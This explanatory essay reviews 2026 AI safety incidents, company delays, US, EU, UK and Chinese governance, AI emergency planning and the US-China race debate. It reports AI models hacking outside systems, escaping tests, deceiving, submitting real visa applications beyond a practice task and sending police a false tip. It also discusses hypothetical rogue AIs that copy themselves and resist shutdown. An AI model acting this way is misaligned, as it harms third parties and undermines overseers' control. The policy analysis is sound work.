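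Fortune (2026) reports that both companies temporarily paused some training after the incidents. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Most of these measures would have been just as sensible before the incidents. The companies deserve credit for publishing embarrassing failures, which makes them look worse than competitors who publish nothing.

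### What the delays cost

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did poorly on alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer for a new model. OpenAI acted on its own test results even though the release would have earned it money. But a model that lies and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so this case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were pleasant to use.

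Anthropic announced several precautions on 30 November. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders from the teams that build models.

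*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei regards a six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, and Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when trading next opened. This is some evidence against the idea that investors punish caution, but rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend and could also have moved the price.

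Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is real. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. The embedded evaluators may also be able to check. The transfer of staff would be hard to fake, since it takes experienced people away from building the next product.

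### What the delays achieve

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, and can use what they learn when pretraining starts in January. They mainly lose six weeks of help from the new AI model. If that model would have made their research 6% faster, for example, six weeks without it would set them back about two and a half days.

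The waiting period is shorter but should have a larger effect. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model as Lifland and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to one model after another. Each wait delays progress by less than its full length because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

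These figures all come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't confirm them. Lifland says his estimates for longer waiting periods are medians with high uncertainty, and the same caution should apply to the others. The estimates also cover only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic wants to use the six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If that succeeds, the next model will be safer even if it arrives at almost the same time.

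Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Amodei is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead and Lifland is estimating how much extra time it gives everyone. The delay could use up much of Anthropic's lead and still give the world only a few days. A precaution that sets a company back a lot and benefits the public only a little is hard to keep up voluntarily, even if the company believes its own warnings.

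The measures also fall far short of Amodei's own aim of an extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, even a 60-day wait, the low end of what he wants the law to require, would add only about four months. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50. After the new essay, Häggström changed the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and repeated that the driver should stop. Amodei replies to such critics that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits. He thinks AI can be built safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but he gives no test by which outsiders could tell when it had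 reached that point.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes events force it to act. The timing of the November measures makes it difficult to call them purely voluntary. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day it joined the stock market, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Amodei may have planned the same measures without any of this, but if the pressure did help, critics have a reason to keep applying it.

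AI companies do act on their warnings, but their delays last weeks, and Amodei thinks the problem needs a year or more. They hold back models that fail their tests, move staff and disclose failures, but they also remove promises that might have forced them to stop for longer. This is roughly what models of racing predict for companies that are worried about AI and have only a small lead, though racing doesn't excuse the insecure test environments.

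A company could also try a longer pause without committing to losing the race. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier company stop its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research, while its staff work on alignment and products. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and resume training if others didn't follow. The usual alternative is to promise to pause once others do, but Irving doubts this would be any easier, since companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. A company that paused first would eventually face a similar difficulty in judging whether enough rivals had joined. Johnson reports that Anthropic meant its delay to nudge competitors towards a larger halt. But Amodei tied the end of the delay to Anthropic's own progress on safety and security, so a rival that joined would have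 no assurance that Anthropic would stay paused after January.

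## How well are governments preparing?

A government could bind rival companies to the same rules, which would give them the assurance that they can't give each other. But governments act slowly. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei writes that he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He was glad that policymakers had started to act, but worried that their early actions were at least a year behind.

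Some of the delay was deliberate. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June Amodei wanted much stronger rules, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

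Governments can act quickly even when legislatures are slow, because presidents and ministers can use existing laws. The US government did this several times in 2026, once within days of a model's release, but its actions were erratic.

### Ad hoc action in Washington

The events leading to President Trump's executive order on frontier models began with Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that in April the company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to fix flaws in their own systems. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he disliked "certain aspects" of it, and that his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned him. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

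The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The signed order gives it up to 30 days, though some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers can refuse to take part. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the tests, which are classified.

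Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step and sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", an export control that applies to a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreigner anywhere could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a limited version of the same model. It had released Fable to the public that same week, Newsday reported, and took both models offline to comply.

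The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department can restore the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments. Fable went back on general release, but Newsday reported that at first only US organisations with the government's approval could use Mythos. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, reportedly at the government's request.

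Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy as volatile and argues that clamping down on a model just before release doesn't slow development. That seems right, because export law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, and a ban on foreign users doesn't stop a company's American staff from using a model to build a better one. But the letter showed that officials can take a frontier model off the market in days, without waiting for Congress. Anthropic and five other companies knew this when they made voluntary promises to the White House in September.

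The June order gave officials until 1 August to design a framework for the voluntary tests, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026) reported in July that the White House had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three companies had jointly sent back edits. The training company Enterprise DNA, a weak source for such a claim, reports that the administration has finalised the framework. The public still can't judge how demanding the tests are. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass them and hackers could take ideas from them. Secrecy about the pass mark, or about what happens to a model that fails,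 is much harder to justify, especially when the companies being tested helped to write the rules.

### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the phrase as a name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of control:

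- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

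On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an auditor and a board committee should also hear about such warnings, which is sensible. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but gives no date or trigger for them.

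Five days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first case came within a week. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

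The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in cybersecurity and infrastructure, in biosecurity, and in the control of models. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will design a system for companies to report incidents. The meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). 120 days is fast for a government, but if METR's trend continues, time horizons will slightly more than double in that time.

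At about the same time, the standards agency NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published more practical guidance, with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The visa applications look like an example. The definition excludes cases where a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because those need a different remedy. The agencies ask companies to restrict each agent's access to what its task requires, build ways to shut it down quickly, run drills and notify the government. They also tell security staff to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

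Companies should share near-misses as well as incidents, under the same guidance. Hoefer compares this to other safety systems, where near-misses show what repeatedly comes close to failing, not just what failed once in an accident. But an honest report describes what engineers knew and when, which a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer could use against the company. A company that can choose whether to report, and how much, therefore has a reason to disclose little.

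### State laws and the bills before Congress

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which will apply from January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The deadline for reporting is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Amodei says Anthropic also helped to pass an Illinois transparency bill, SB 315, in early 2026. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. They also depend on someone in government being able to act on a report. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the official who receives one would need to work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage, and that no law specifies how.

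The federal government has put some of its effort into limiting state regulation of AI. Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) pushed for a single national approach, and the law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, notes that the order set up a Justice Department task force for AI litigation. By June the department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and members of both parties had drafted a bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The federal rules for frontier models were still voluntary, so although there is a good case for one national standard instead of fifty, there was not yet a binding one to replace state laws.

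Three proposals in Congress would change that, though none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws alone. They differ in what else they demand:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. That could leave companies guessing about what would get a model blocked.
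- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval at that stage wouldn't by itself stop the company from using the model in its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

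Eighteen months is five doublings of METR's time horizon, or a 32-fold increase, so the strongest proposed powers could arrive after the period in which Amodei and others most want to use them. But a regulator needs time to hire people and write rules, and a rushed one might repeat the confusion of June. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the chances of all three proposals, but a bill would normally still need Trump's signature.

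### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a code of practice describes how they can comply. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act's Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, takes effect in August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, until as late as December 2027.

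Europe's larger problem is that American companies build most of the models it wants to regulate. The EU negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, and Anthropic offered it in early June. Chatham House reports that the American export letter cut off that access days later. For a while, European officials could not examine the model, even though they had strong legal reasons to do so.

Britain, by contrast, has strong testing but little law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, including the Claude model that took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, his office said in November. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported in December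 that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. That order makes some sense, because Britain can't regulate companies in California. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a domestic law could give the institute a right to test models that it now tests only when companies agree.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public to register them and pass a security assessment, which is largely about political and social content. This shows that the government can make companies submit to checks before release, but there is much less evidence about whether those checks would catch a model that tried to escape human control. China's counterpart to the foreign testing institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing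 research bodies.

### What an emergency would require

Rules of this kind are meant to prevent disasters, but a government also needs a plan in case prevention fails. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Somebody would have to notice, and one agency would have to be in charge, with the legal power to make cloud companies shut down the right machines. Its staff would need enough technical skill to tell whether the shutdown worked, and they should have practised beforehand because they may have only hours to respond.

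Detection is already a weak point. In July, an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer reports that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The tip did little harm, and a single web form submission is easier to miss than a model copying itself around the internet. But Anthropic took about two months to notice despite having full access to its own records, and the police found out only because Anthropic told them.

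Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments plan for such events in the wrong way. Officials usually rank dangers by likelihood and then prepare for the worst of the likely ones. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans failed to anticipate a disease that, like Covid-19, could be spread by people without symptoms. Experts disagree so widely about the likelihood of different AI dangers that ranking them this way means little. The alternative is to list many different crises, identify what a government would need to be able to do in each, and prepare the abilities that are needed repeatedly.

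The team wrote 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each group they varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm, so one type of scenario wouldn't dominate. They also listed 65 abilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every pairing of scenario and ability, a rater decides whether the ability would help, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores how well it would work and how much it would harm bystanders.

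Raters have so far assessed 13 of the 65 abilities, each no more than twice, and judged that 12 would generally need preparation. Governments could partly rely on existing institutions for biological and cyber crises, but much less for loss of control, where some scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once. When a response needs that many abilities, even small gaps in preparation can make it likely to fail. If each of 12 essential abilities had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time.

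Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities the team tried. Both are useful in almost any crisis and cheap to prepare. But when the team counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models in 32%. A government that has only set up committees probably still has the harder preparation to do.

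The small research team that produced these numbers admits they are guesses. The team estimated what a government would need and did not check what any government has. The evidence about British planning is firmer. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Its risk register classes AI as a long-running pressure rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led a review of all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team look for weaknesses in the results. Mengesha and colleagues consider this review the only current route for planning for an AI emergency in Britain, and found that nobody had named a body to take responsibility for the work across departments.

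### How to contain an AI that people no longer control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how people might respond after losing control of an AI system. It proposes matching the response to the incident, based on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. The paper includes no experiment or exercise.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock markets during a crash, for a crisis in which thousands of trading and logistics agents react to each other faster than anyone can follow. None of those agents is trying to seize power, so breaking the links between them should end the crisis. An AI that resists shutdown would adapt to any fixed rule, so for that case he recommends a series of deliberate steps, each requiring higher authorisation than the last. Officials would begin by isolating systems,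 then cut networks and computing, and in the worst case switch off power grids. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because an AI could hide copies of itself on ordinary people's devices and wait for the networks to come back.

Shutting down power and networks on a large scale could cut off medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in backup food, drug and power supplies, partly because leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown if it looks as deadly as the AI it is meant to stop. Such backups would also help in a war or a solar storm, which makes them easier to justify to people who doubt the AI threat.

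He deliberately leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, which may be the hardest parts. Officials would have to know whether an AI was resisting them before they could choose between his two approaches, and one that was would have a strong incentive to make the incident look like an accident. They would also need other governments' help to cut off a system that had spread abroad.

Researchers at RAND, a think tank that advises the US government, did much of the earlier work in 2025. By Gruetzemacher's account, Somani and colleagues proposed an emergency preparedness framework that emphasised organisational readiness and coordination, and Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning was urgent and outlined the institutions it would need. Michael Vermeer examined the technical options for stopping a rogue AI worldwide: shutting down the internet, setting off electromagnetic pulses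 at high altitude, or releasing other AI programs to hunt it or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer found that completely shutting down the global internet would be particularly difficult, and was unsure that competing programs could beat a rogue AI. Mengesha and colleagues criticise RAND's loss-of-control plan for covering one kind of crisis in depth and leaving out the others, though the plan would still be a good starting point for a government that has none.

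### Attention, expertise, legal power and will

Governments may fail to notice a danger, or notice it but lack the authority to act, and these problems need different remedies. Until recently, the main problem was a lack of attention. Amodei recalls that policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app. During 2026, attention improved more than any other part of government preparation, as heads of government took up the subject and members of Congress wrote bills about it. Most of this attention followed incidents in which models hacked things or escaped from tests, so it may fade if a year passes without more of them.

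Expertise has improved less evenly. The American practices for incident response are detailed and clearly written by people who understand AI agents, and Britain's institute can test models itself. But officials can't plan around evidence they haven't seen, and hiring more specialists may not give them access to it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in October that a friend at Anthropic, citing inside information, expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. Patel thought that anyone who believed this should make the evidence public (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

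Governments have gained legal power over AI mostly through state laws, European rules and an American export power that was never designed for AI safety. The limits of these powers might not matter in an obvious emergency, because companies would probably do what officials asked. Law matters more in doubtful cases, when a developer insists that its model is safe and a shutdown would cost it a fortune. A voluntary framework is weakest in those cases, and the US government won't have anything better for frontier models unless Congress acts.

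Political will is harder to measure, though campaign money gives some indication. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin report that it raised nothing in the third quarter of 2026, and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. Funds that favour safety rules were meanwhile raising and spending millions. Hashim and Irwin aren't neutral observers, because their newsletter's reporting helped to provoke the staff objections, but Leading the Future's filings are public. Political will has therefore grown more among voters, candidates and donors than in the White House, where Trump cut the government's testing period by two-thirds in June and was still telling companies to police themselves in September.

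## Does rivalry between the United States and China justify going fast?

A US law could slow down every American AI company at once, but it wouldn't bind companies in China. Many people who accept that AI is dangerous oppose slowing down much for this reason. Their argument has four premises:

1. If the United States doesn't build superintelligence, China will.
2. The first country to build it will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
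3. That country will be able to control what it builds.
4. Slowing down would give up the American lead.

The argument for going fast works only if all four premises are true. If China won't build superintelligence, there is no hurry. If the advantage of building it first is small or brief, the US could live with coming second. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first will be harmed along with everyone else. And if the US lead would survive a slowdown, the US can be careful and still come first.

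### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024. He predicted that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman 2024). He also thought a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the US could "cash in" part of it to spend extra time on alignment when that mattered most. Later that year a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

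Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a fuller case, arguing that powerful AI could do the work of surveillance and repression for which dictatorships have always needed people. A new model could also help an army within weeks. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Mythos, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. Anthropic also fears that companies in a close race would skip safety tests and that governments would be afraid to regulate them. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

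Few people at Anthropic would conclude from this that the US should go as fast as possible. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he also wants to slow down. In testimony to Congress, Jack Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, called winning the race necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the chip export controls it supports, because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

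### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

China wants to lead in AI. Anthropic reports that the state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the army is buying commercial models to coordinate drone swarms. But much of China's policy, including its AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy, which a government can do without trying to build superintelligence.

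Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the US to superintelligence. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-linked people and organisations built and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which benefit when officials think regulation would help China.

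Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government could be running a project in secret. China might also build superintelligence without any government decision to race. Chinese AI companies want customers and profits as much as American ones do, and they could keep improving their models until they reached superintelligence. So the first premise may be true even if the two governments are not racing each other. This matters for diplomacy because Beijing would find it easier to restrain its companies than to abandon a national goal. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it becomes convinced that the US already is.

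### How large is the American lead?

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, and added that such estimates are uncertain. If the lead is six months, METR's trend implies that American models can do tasks about three times as long as the best Chinese models can.

The lead in hardware is much larger. Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis of the companies' plans that Anthropic cites. Anthropic says Chinese companies have kept up through talent, workarounds to export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant of the factors in the gap that the US can control. Anthropic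 thinks closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months.

Distillation weakens the fourth premise. Chinese companies that learn from American models will improve more slowly when those models do, so a six-month American delay should shrink the lead by less than six months. Nobody knows how much less, because Chinese companies also do good research of their own.

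*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses Amodei's claim, in his September essay, that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. If they slow down more, he thinks, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and perhaps dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. This rule allows a slowdown of several months, but American companies have used almost none of it. Anthropic's six-week training delay put off dangerous capabilities by an estimated 2 to 3 days. A sensible government would keep some of the lead in reserve, since nobody can measure it exactly and using all of it would produce the close race that Anthropic fears. But rivalry with China can't explain why the companies haven't slowed down by even a month.

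The lead is also too short for the alignment work that a slowdown is supposed to allow. Amodei wants an extra year or two for this work, and Lifland thinks it needs many years. A lead of a few months would be too short for either of them, and 24 months would be enough only for Amodei. If alignment will take longer than the lead, the US needs China's cooperation. Lifland and his colleagues therefore want the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, they would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's rule, so they mainly disagree about whether to pause and seek a deal first.

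### What would the winner win?

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military power would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The new AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding every hidden submarine or shooting down every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. Bauschard adds that producing drones also takes minerals, factories, energy and trained people, and the country with the best model may not lead in those.

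Anthropic describes the rivalry as "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line. This makes its case more believable but less urgent. A country might reasonably accept a large risk of disaster if coming second meant permanent subjection. But if it meant having less influence over the world's AI rules for a few years, even a small risk of extinction would not be worth taking.

People also disagree about how dangerous a Chinese lead would be for other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that repression inside China doesn't show that China threatens anyone else. That is a fair point, but a government with overwhelming power and few checks on its leaders could become a threat later.

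The premise about control is the weakest of the four, given how often models escaped their limits in 2026. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but, when discussing China, assumes it will obey whichever government owns it. If a Chinese company lost control of a superintelligence, Americans would be in as much danger as if an American company had. The US therefore has a selfish reason to help Chinese researchers with alignment. Rendall and colleagues recommend joint safety research partly because, even if the race continued, whoever finished first would know more about alignment. Some of that knowledge could also make models more capable, so the two countries would have to choose carefully what to share.

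### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' assumptions that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the country in front.

The leader might provoke a war. If China believed that an American project would soon be able to disarm it, a limited attack on data centres or chip factories could look safer than waiting. The US could avoid this only in one of three ways:

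- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and the US has no reason to race either.
- China doesn't know how far the project has got. This is unlikely, because spies and satellites would notice the buildings, the electricity use and the movement of researchers.
- China expects to win. But then the race is very close, and the US has no spare time for safety.

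Chinese spies could erase the American lead by stealing the research, and security good enough to stop them would give China more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous thing a country could lose control of. To get that far ahead of all other AI systems, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop new safety methods. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over the United States as well as China, which could end American democracy.

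Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. In their example, the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If the US considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if inspections could lower the chance of China building one to below 10%, waiting would be better. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

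War may be less likely than this suggests. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres that look harmless. But they also note that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

A more damaging reply is that companies may build superintelligence for profit. Katzke and Futerman assume that a government that doesn't see superintelligence's military value has no motive to race for it, but a Chinese company could build it while the Chinese government paid little attention. The US would then have a reason to stay ahead even if the Chinese government wasn't racing.

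The conclusion also depends on how likely governments think a loss of control is. If American officials put the chance at 1%, then in the example they should keep building unless they are 99% sure that China won't. The trap is therefore a strong argument only to people who already fear losing control. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

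### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might restrain each other even without trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals could disable the project, for instance with a cyberattack on its data centres. Since every government knows this, none should expect such an attempt to succeed. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, as strategists once did with nuclear weapons, and is not calling for attacks. It also warns against racing, because officials afraid of losing the race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the AI, which it calls "global Russian roulette".

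MAIM has some appeal because AI data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a government to act before a project succeeds, based on guesses about its progress. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A government could easily attack over a false alarm, or wait until it was too late. Gradual progress makes it even harder to judge when to act, because no single new model would clearly justify an attack.

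It is also unclear whether a cyberattack could do enough damage. *Against racing to AGI*, by two of the same researchers (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), objects that countries could harden their projects against sabotage until only the threat of missiles remained, which would be much less stable. Companies are already strengthening their security for good reasons, such as keeping criminals from stealing their models, and this also makes quiet sabotage a less reliable option for rivals.

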